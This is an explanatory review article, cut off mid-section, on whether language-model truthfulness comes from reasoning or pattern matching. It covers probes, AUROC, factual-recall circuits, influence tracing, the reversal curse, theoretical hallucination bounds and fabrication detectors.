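# Whether language-model truthfulness reflects reasoning or pattern matching

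## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions correctly. Asked "In which city was Barack Obama born?", a current model will normally answer "Honolulu". A model's truthfulness is the degree to which its statements are true and it declines to answer when it lacks the information. The term does not imply that the model intends to be honest. Researchers disagree about where truthfulness comes from. Some hold that models reach true answers by reasoning, or at least have an internal representation of what is true. Others hold that models match patterns, and that a model answers "Honolulu" because its training text paired Obama with Honolulu often enough for it to reproduce the pairing.

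A pattern-matching explanation is easy to give for the birthplace question. "Barack Obama", "born" and "Honolulu" appear together in the training text, training leaves an association in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the question triggers it. This is factual recall, which means producing a stored fact with no document to consult. It is harder to say what "it reasoned" would mean here, because nothing in the question lets anyone work out where Obama was born.

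The question "In which year did the state where Barack Obama was born join the United States?" has two steps. A model that reasoned would first identify Hawaii and then find the year it became a state, 1959. The same procedure would work for a person and a year that no training text had put together. A model that matched a pattern would reach 1959 without identifying Hawaii, perhaps because some biography mentions the date of statehood next to Obama's date of birth. Or it might wrongly answer 1818, the year Illinois joined, because Obama is so closely associated with Chicago, and that error would suggest pattern matching. Much of the dispute arises because a correct answer alone doesn't show which process produced it.

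A model can also have both facts it needs and still fail to combine them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test in which models chose between two scientists and separately answered questions about the fact that ruled out one and the fact that fitted the other. One Claude configuration answered both separate questions correctly on 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist on 19% of those items.

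The debate tends to conflate giving true answers, detecting fabrications, and understanding that something is true. Giving true answers concerns only output, and even a printed almanac does it. A fabrication is false content that a model presents as fact, which most papers call hallucination. Detecting fabrications means telling them apart from correct answers, and it can be done by the model itself or by a separate tool that reads the model's outputs or internal activity. Either can succeed for reasons that have little to do with truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that the same association between Obama and Chicago can produce the true sentence that he studied there and the false sentence that he was born there. A detector that had only learned to pick up strong associations would accept both.

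Understanding that a statement is true is the hardest of these abilities to define. It should at least involve grasping some of what the statement implies. For example, if Obama was born in Honolulu, he was not born in Chicago. People who call language models "stochastic parrots" think the models combine word forms without reference to meaning, so they deny that models have this ability, however accurate the models' answers are.

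### What a language model computes

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process is called next-token prediction, and chatbots produce all their text this way.

Each run passes through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. An operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens into the hidden states of later ones, but not from later tokens to earlier ones.

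Cheang and colleagues, building on earlier work by Geva and others, describe how these parts produce "Honolulu". Early layers add attributes of Obama to the hidden states at the words "Barack Obama". In the middle layers, attention carries those attributes to the last token of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the attribute needed to answer the question.

The number of layers is fixed, so a single run can do only a fixed amount of work in sequence. A chain of thought, the text a model writes as working before it gives its answer, gets around this. Once the model has written "Obama was born in Hawaii", the word "Hawaii" is part of its input, and the next run can start from there. The intermediate result of a two-step question may therefore sit in the hidden states, where nobody sees it without special tools, or on the page. (It may also not exist at all.)

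### Probes, and how to score them

A probe is one of those special tools: a small classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from hidden states. To build one, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run each through the model and save a hidden state from some layer. They usually take it at the final token, because, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) explain in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, attention has by then let that position gather information from the whole sentence. Then they fit a logistic regression:

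p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results; σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. For a toy hidden state of two numbers, h = (1.5, 0.5), with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. Fitting means adjusting w and b until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. The model itself stays as it was. The list w then marks out a truth direction: the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the probability. (Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average hidden state from every h, and do without b.)

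Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could learn the task itself from raw information in the hidden state, and its success would then reveal little about the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a linear probe as simple enough to read what a state encodes. Even so, a successful probe shows only that the property can be read from the hidden state, not that the model uses it.

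The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is worse than the idea. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a probe gave these (invented) scores:

| Statement | Label | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | 0.9 |
| Obama was born in Honolulu. | true | 0.7 |
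| 37 + 15 = 52. | true | 0.4 |
| Obama was born in Chicago. | false | 0.6 |
| Paris is in Australia. | false | 0.3 |
| 37 + 15 = 60. | false | 0.2 |

Three true items and three false ones make nine true-false pairs. The statement about Paris and France, at 0.9, scores higher than all three false items, as does the one about Honolulu, at 0.7. The correct sum, at 0.4, scores higher than the two lowest false items but lower than the Chicago statement. The true item therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ordering gives 1.0, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks false items above true ones.

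AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe would misclassify the correct sum and the Chicago statement, for an accuracy of 67%. Which measure matters depends on the use, but AUROC is safer when one class is much more common than the other. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a detector that gives every answer the same score can reach 90% accuracy by labelling them all correct, but its AUROC is 0.5 because a tie counts as half a win.

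This method can use two different kinds of label. Statement truth labels record whether a sentence supplied by the researcher, such as "Obama was born in Chicago", is true. Answer correctness labels record whether the model's own answer to a question is right. Discussions of whether models "know" the truth often conflate the two, but Poulis and colleagues distinguish them as "input-truth" and "output-truth".

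The difference matters because the two targets allow different shortcuts. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes some correctness probes that read the hidden state after the question and before the first token of the answer. No statement exists yet to be true or false, so a probe that succeeds may be detecting how easy or familiar the question is. When researchers apply statement-truth probes to a model's own answers, the probes may track what the model treats as true rather than what is true, according to *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025). Such a probe would then give a high score to an error the model has firmly stored.

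### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who test language models, contains the most explicit recent attempt to define the contested words. It distinguishes three ways of reaching a correct answer.

Memorisation is the capacity to reproduce a previously seen sequence of tokens almost exactly. It typically fails if the wording changes more than slightly. One example of a question that relies on memorisation is a multiple-choice item asking which fallacy consists in arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which a person or model that has never met the term cannot normally derive from the question.

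Nwadike and colleagues use "comprehension" to mean factual associations between tokens that hold up under paraphrase. One option for the question "Sammy wanted to go to where the people were. Where might he go?" is "populated areas", and the link between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick it. The label is an odd choice, since most readers would take "comprehension" to mean something closer to understanding. A sceptic would readily call this kind of robust association pattern matching.

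Reasoning is a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects the concepts in the question to those in the answer. It can be written as a series of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, which halts when the current state passes some test. It is essential that both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the intermediate states. For example, a question may present a flawed argument from a study of early education to a policy for all children, and ask the reader to find the option that exposes the flaw. This view of reasoning can be traced to Descartes, who separated intuition from deduction, and to Locke, who held that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it has to search for others to put between them.

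Which of these categories an item belongs to depends on what was in the model's training text. Nwadike and colleagues imagine a model that has seen three school maths problems of some type and another that has seen 10,000. The first model may need reasoning to solve the next problem of that type, while the second may need only comprehension. A benchmark with "reasoning" in its name can therefore measure something else.

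Taken strictly, their definition excludes the question about Hawaii, because two look-ups in a fixed order involve no choice of step and no decision about when to stop. Looser definitions are more useful for most of the experiments on truthfulness. Reasoning is computing intermediate results and using them to reach an answer, in a way that carries over to new combinations. Pattern matching is answering from learned associations or resemblance to training text, without deriving the answer from intermediate results. The critics have a similar distinction in mind. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) says apparent reasoning may be the retrieval of trained responses by surface features rather than flexible adaptation.

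### Why the choice may be a false one

There are several reasons to doubt that "reasoning or pattern matching" is a question with only two possible answers. The simplest is that people also recall facts without reasoning, as when someone answers "Honolulu" when asked for a person's birthplace. A model that retrieves the birthplace is in the same position as everyone else who knows it, so it would be strange to hold the retrieval against the model.

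In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) defends the sharp distinction. Højer argues that the research literature defines reasoning vaguely, and that where the definitions are specific, they require it to be logical and systematic, which nothing in next-token training enforces. A language model is formally a Markov process, because the probabilities for the next token depend only on the text currently in its window. On this view, reasoning-like output is a statistical regularity that happens to follow logic most of the time. The complaint about vagueness is fair. The formal point seems weaker, because the "current state" is the entire window, including any working the model has written there. A person restricted to one finite notebook would fit much the same description. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues instead that imitating successful reasoners closely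 enough to solve new problems is itself a form of reasoning.

Comparing models with people raises a different challenge. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. In one problem, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the task is to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both groups often answered "warmer", though both did well when the soup was on the stove. People averaged 71%, and their errors resembled those of the models. Irrelevant details had a large effect, with 79% of people answering correctly when coffee was on the table but fewer than 1% when it was stew. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that if sensitivity to content proves that a system isn't reasoning, then people don't "really reason" either.

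That is a good argument against the standard, but a weaker one for any particular account of models. The gap between coffee and stew is so wide that participants may have been reading the scene differently, perhaps because they wondered why it mentioned a stove, and Studdiford and Lupyan grant that the problems are somewhat ambiguous. The strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%, also scored higher than the human participants and resembled them less. In the models whose internals they could examine, Studdiford and Lupyan found some components that responded to the abstract relation in a problem and others that responded to its content. Disabling the content-sensitive components reduced the resemblance to people more than disabling the others did. A single model therefore holds both kinds of representation, which makes it awkward to ask which of the two it uses.

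Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum defined by how much preceding text the next token depends on. They trained a small model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. In one version of the training data, the working restates the current equation after every operation: subtract 10 from both sides, current equation −4(2x + 13) = −132, and so on until x = 10. Each step then depends on little more than the line above it and resembles steps the model has seen many times, but the steps combine into solutions it has never seen. On this account, step-by-step reasoning is made of pattern recognition, in steps small enough to reuse. In a related experiment on artificial data, models learned to reproduce over 95% of the possible chains after training on as little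 as one in a hundred billion of them. Training on working that never restated the equation gave no better accuracy than training with no working at all. However, models trained on frequent restating were more easily thrown off by a wrong step inserted into their working.

Even an exact definition of pattern matching does not separate it cleanly from reasoning. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define pattern matching as swapping fragments that have behaved alike. Suppose a learner has seen the same year of statehood given for Obama's home state and for that of Bruno Mars, who was also born in Honolulu, but has seen the capital given only for Mars's. It can swap one phrase for the other and supply the capital of Obama's home state without any concept of Hawaii. Chang and colleagues trained small models from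 scratch on artificial two-step tasks of this form, t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where the intermediate result f₁(x₁, x₂) never appears in the data. The models that succeeded had sorted their hidden states into clusters, one for each intermediate result. They had formed an internal equivalent of "Hawaii" and used it for new combinations, as the looser definition of reasoning requires.

The exact definition does set a limit on which inputs a learner can reach through such swaps. Chang and colleagues call the inputs within that limit the learner's coverage, and they can compute it from the training data alone. Inside the coverage, accuracy rose with the number of contexts in which two fragments had behaved alike. Outside it, the models stayed at chance, about one in fifty, however long they were trained. Even a perfect reasoner would have done no better, because the underlying tables were random.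 Facts about people and states are not random in this way, and a model that answers correctly about them outside its coverage must be doing something other than swapping.

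## The case that answering factual questions is retrieval, not reasoning

The retrieval view is the fairly narrow claim that a model that answers a factual question with "Honolulu" looks the answer up rather than working it out. Someone who holds this view can accept that models reason about other things but still deny that good scores on factual questions are evidence of reasoning.

### How a model looks up a fact

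In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They call Beats Music the subject, ownership the relation and Apple the attribute. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

Their main tool was to cut connections. Only attention can move information from one token to another, so if cutting the last token's attention to the subject ruins the answer, something important was passing there. Cutting it over a few middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting the last token's attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%, and this damage came at earlier layers. The last token therefore receives the relation first and information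 about the subject afterwards. Together with other interventions, this gave a mechanism with three steps:

1. The early layers load the hidden state at the subject's last token with attributes. For "Iron Man", the words that this hidden state favoured in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".
2. The relation passes to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to extract one attribute from the subject's hidden state.

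(The summary by Cheang and colleagues differs slightly, since there the attributes themselves travel in the middle layers.)

The attributes come mostly from the feed-forward parts of the early layers, which process each token separately. Switching off these parts in ten layers cut the share of subject-related words in the hidden state by about 88%, while switching off attention in ten layers cut it by less than 30%. Extraction then selects the right attribute from many candidates, since that attribute had ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the word ranking computed from the subject's hidden state. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head, one of the units that carry out attention in parallel, whose weights paired that subject with that attribute.

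This looks a lot like a table, with subjects as rows and relations as columns. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes before the relation and attention only carries information forwards, so the model must build the same hidden state for Beats Music whichever relation follows. Building that enriched state is therefore more like retrieving stored information than taking a step towards an answer, though one could object that the state is an intermediate result, which would make the process a small piece of reasoning.

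The evidence is limited because both models are small and old, the prompts all need a single fact, and attention visibly extracted the answer in only about 70% of cases. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also reports attention heads that depend mostly on the relation and very little on the subject. For a birthplace question, such heads would raise the probability of many cities at once. This explains why wrong answers of the right type appear among a model's top candidates, and means that part of a factual answer comes from the form of the question alone. Preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

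### Where in the training data the answers come from

If models retrieve factual answers, researchers should be able to trace those answers to training documents that contain them. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried this with two models from Cohere, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion.

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how much less likely a model's answer would become if one document were removed from the training data and the model were retrained. They made the estimates from the trained model because retraining it for each of millions of documents would take too much computation. The calculation measures how closely the direction in which the document would push each weight during training matches the direction that would make the answer more likely, with a correction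 for how the weights interact. A score of 1 means that the document raised the logarithm of the answer's probability by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

The researchers scored 5 million documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were small maths problems that the models solved with written working, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. For each question, the researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 7.4% of its reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure (one asked when the Beinecke Library opened), which probably explains why fewer of their answers were found.

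For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample included documents containing the result of a step, but they ranked outside the top 500 and had little influence. The influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas each factual question mostly had its own set of influential documents. Control questions that resembled the maths problems but needed no working mostly showed no such overlap.

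This is good evidence that the two kinds of question draw on training differently, and it counts against extending the retrieval view to everything a model does. But the 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple sums. Their estimates also cover only the feed-forward weights and leave out later fine-tuning. Unexpectedly, influence in the larger model was spread over more documents for factual questions than for reasoning questions. They suggest that a fact may need to appear many times in training for a model to memorise it.

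The texts that most influence a model's answer often don't state the fact, although a simple picture of retrieval also predicts that they will. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights and tested it on 5,415 facts. For each fact, they gave the finished model one more training step on a chosen sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Wikipedia sentences that stated the fact raised it by 0.52% on average. The sentences that their influence method ranked highest raised it by 0.90%, even though fewer of them stated the fact than the results of an ordinary keyword search did. They found the same split across all 365 million passages of the training data, where the influential passages raised the probability by 2.11% and the keyword results by 0.83%.

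Many of the influential passages only partly matched the question. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had apparently guessed the city from the first name. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess.

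The Addis Ababa answer is crude pattern matching, not retrieval of a stored fact. The Dutch answer could be an inference from birthplace to language or a bare association between "Amsterdam" and "Dutch", and influence scores don't distinguish between the two. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, since a fully trained model has little left to learn from a sentence it learned early in training. Chang and colleagues suspect this happens with the most common facts. They also found that the influential texts stated the fact more often for larger models and with longer training, which supports the retrieval view.

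### Facts that work in one direction only

Anyone who learns that Honolulu is the capital of Hawaii can also say which state has Honolulu as its capital. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't do this. They invented people and facts, such as Daphne Barrington directing "A Journey Through Time", and trained GPT-3 further on 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first, the model produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. In that reversed test, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. More data, other model sizes and extra examples in both orders made no difference.

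GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is harder to interpret, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained and the model may have learned to withhold personal information. But Llama models that weren't trained to withhold it had the same difficulty.

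The result fits the three-step mechanism well. Training on "A is B" changes the hidden state for A so that it yields B, but does not reward changing the hidden state for B. Yet GPT-4 easily reverses "A is B" when the statement is in the prompt. The model can therefore draw the inference, but training does not add the reversed versions of the facts it stores.

(Not every swap is a fair test. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" need not follow from "A is B". "Obama is a lawyer" does not mean that a question about a lawyer should bring up Obama.)

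Later work attributes the reversal curse partly to the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which was trained with a different objective, against 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because most facts appear rarely, so many will appear in only one order. They propose training on every text a second time, with the word order reversed but names left intact.

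That remedy supplies the missing direction rather than teaching the model to infer it. Looking for a deeper cause, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial facts in which each person or thing was a single symbol instead of a name made of several tokens. These models learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. Wang and Sun conjecture that with real names, a model represents a person one way when reading about them and another way when predicting their name, so it never connects the two.

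Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, go further and dispute that the failure is a fundamental limit. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, and a model with 1 billion weights went from almost no correct reversals to 50%, without seeing any reversed facts. They also prove that the method works in a one-layer transformer, but the proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which is much of what a model would have to learn.

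A model that answers in both directions may still store a fact separately for each direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had overcome the reversal curse by learning to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence. Accuracy fell to 0% if training never required the model to predict the first-named item. (The sentences about Alice do require this.) The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. The models seemed to have stored two entries, although these could be linked in a more complicated way that a linear probe would miss.

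Current models still have this problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) analyses 4 million responses from 13 models and estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 have stored 95–98% of the facts in its benchmark. Many of the remaining errors are failures to recall a stored fact, especially for rare facts and reverse questions, although thinking before answering corrects a good share of them.

### Facts that nobody could work out

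A stranger's birthday can't be worked out by reasoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They call such facts arbitrary, because no pattern in the rest of the data connects the person to the date. The idea comes from Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contrasts arbitrary facts with facts that can be worked out from rules.

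Kalai and colleagues prove a minimum error rate for base models on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. The minimum depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. This rate estimates how often a new question will be about a fact the model has never seen. Similarly, if 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 logged sightings are of species seen only once, about one in five future sightings should be of a species not yet on the list. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, the model can only guess it.

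With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to answers it rates as likely with how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Training on text prediction tends to make δ small.

Suppose there are 100 million training examples, 20 million of them are birthdays that appear only once, and δ is zero. Then sr is 0.20, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055, and the third is about 0.0146, so the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also show that, with these numbers, some calibrated method has an error rate of at most about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible. The bound weakens quickly with less data. At the same singleton rate,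 the minimum is 7.7% with 1 million examples, and with 10,000 the formula gives a negative number and so sets no minimum.

A model can escape the bound by being badly calibrated, for example by saying "I don't know" far more often than its training text does. Kalai and colleagues therefore hold that errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, even though looking up an answer isn't reasoning.

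The theorem assumes that each correct answer is drawn at random, independently of all the others. Reasoning therefore can't help with a birthday the model didn't see in training, which is why the argument appeals to proponents of the retrieval view. *Innovation* (2026) states the earlier version's corresponding condition, that no unseen statement is much more likely than another to be true. Because the proof assumes there are no useful patterns, it can't show how many real facts lack them.

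Kalai and colleagues' own counterexample is counting letters, where a rule determines the answer. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working, applied the rule by spelling the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

Many facts are less arbitrary than birthdays but harder to derive than letter counts. For example, a birthplace makes some native languages much more likely than others. Other facts can be derived by combining arbitrary ones, such as the year Obama's birth state joined the Union. Geva and colleagues tested only single-fact prompts, so their experiments don't show what a model does with a question that combines facts.

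Even when a model cannot derive an answer, it may be able to check one. No rule yields Kalai's birthday, but the calendar excludes 31 June, and a date of birth later than his doctorate would be wrong whatever the true date is. Truthfulness also includes declining to answer, and here a language model differs from a table. A table returns nothing when it has no entry for a person, but a language model always produces a next token, so something other than retrieving a date must explain why it outputs "I don't know" instead of a date.

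## The case that detecting fabrications is pattern matching

If a model outputs "I don't know" for a stranger's birthday and "Honolulu" for Obama's birthplace, something inside it must differ between the two cases. Tools that catch fabrications rely on such differences, and many work well enough that researchers have credited models with knowing when they are wrong. Sceptics accept that the differences exist but argue that detectors pick up how familiar a name is, how strongly it is associated with the answer, or what kind of question the dataset contains. Because these features usually accompany correct answers, a detector could use them to catch fabrications without detecting truth itself.

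### How detectors work

Some detectors are probes trained with labels for whether each answer was correct. Others use the model's confidence, such as the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. One confidence method, P(True), prompts the model to label a statement as (A) correct or (B) incorrect. The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

Resampling needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers ask the same question several times, letting the software choose tokens with some randomness, and sort the answers into groups that mean the same thing. They then compute the semantic entropy, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 detectors, define as

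H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose a model gives Obama's birthplace as Honolulu nine times, in various wordings, and as Chicago once. With natural logarithms, H is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33. Ten different birthdays for a stranger give ln 10, or about 2.30, which suggests that the model is making them up. But a model that answered "Chicago" all ten times would score 0, exactly like one that always answered "Honolulu". Resampling can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

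### Errors that resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues argue that checking a model's hidden states misses much the same fabrications as checking its confidence. They took 12,293 queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had LLaMA-3-8B complete sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The queries covered only people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. The model got 3,506 of them right.

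To sort the 8,787 errors, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, meaning that the model had relied heavily on the name. There were 1,406 of these. In the other 7,381 errors, which they called "unassociated", the model had produced a plausible name or date that depended much less on whom the question was about.

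The claim that Obama was born in Chicago illustrates an associated error. Completing "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" illustrates an unassociated one. (Neither example comes from the data, which contain no birthplaces.)

Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. Corrupting the hidden states at the person's name, or at the last token, disrupted both similarly. By layer 25, the last-token hidden states had come to differ from person to person for both correct answers and associated errors, with an average similarity of about 0.2 within each group. For unassociated errors the similarity was about 0.5, probably because their hidden states still mostly reflected the wording the prompts shared.

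Cheang and colleagues then trained and tested detectors on correct answers and one kind of error at a time. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B:

| What the detector reads | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
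| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Resampling showed the same gap, at 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones. Mistral-7B gave similar results. The row for page views is the most informative, because that detector uses only how famous the person is and nothing about the model, yet it catches unassociated errors as well as the model's own confidence does.

Some of the contrast in these numbers comes from how the answers were sorted. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, which they used to define the groups, and the threshold also selects errors that depend on the name more than the average correct answer does. In addition, 0.69 is well above guessing, so the last hidden state does contain something that separates associated errors from correct answers. That may be a trace of truth or something simpler, such as the model being worse at questions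 about spouses than at questions about birth dates.

Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues tuned one copy of LLaMA to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, and another to refuse questions that had produced associated errors. They also trained both copies on correct answers that the copies were supposed to keep. On new questions, the first copy refused 82% of those with unassociated errors, while the second refused only 33% of those with associated errors. The first copy also refused 28% of the questions with associated errors and 29.5% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, so its refusals did not separate associated errors from correct answers.

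A test that mixes the two kinds of error can hide all this. Because AUROC compares correct answers with errors in pairs, a detector's score on the mixture is the average of its two separate scores, weighted by the number of errors of each kind. Take a detector that scores 0.9 on unassociated errors and 0.6 on associated ones (illustrative values, though close to the measured ones):

(7,381 × 0.9 + 1,406 × 0.6) / 8,787 ≈ 0.85

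A score of 0.85 looks respectable. If the detector did nothing but guess on associated errors, it would still score 0.84.

The mix of errors also depends on whom users ask about. For the people with the fewest page views, 94% of the model's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For those with the most, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors about famous people were associated errors, which detectors miss. Cheang and colleagues point out that a large share of users' questions may well be about famous people.

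### Features for familiar names

If detectors mostly register familiarity, the model should represent familiarity somewhere. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find such a representation in Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and a feature is active when it is part of the sum.

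Ferrando and colleagues tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the share of known items and the share of unknown items that activated it. Some features were active almost only on known items and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them worked for all four types. "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-entity feature.

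Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these features. When they added the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states of the smaller Gemma model's chat version, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown items. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented an answer when they added the known-entity direction. The unknown-entity direction also weakened the attention heads that extract facts about a name, which links it to the recall mechanism. The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Still, this is good evidence that familiarity helps determine whether a model answers or declines.

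However, these features respond to a name rather than a statement. An active feature at "Barack Obama" means that the model can recall facts about him, but the next fact it produces may still be wrong.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. An online review of the paper describes a circuit that makes the model refuse to answer by default, as if every name were unfamiliar, until known-entity features switch the circuit off. The review gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact in question, and the model then makes something up. On this account, a model is most likely to fabricate facts about people whose names it recognises but about whom it has stored too little information.

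### The same fact in unfamiliar wording

If detectors respond to familiarity, they should also do worse when a statement no longer looks like the text the model trained on. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, rewriting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or machine-translating them into French and Spanish.

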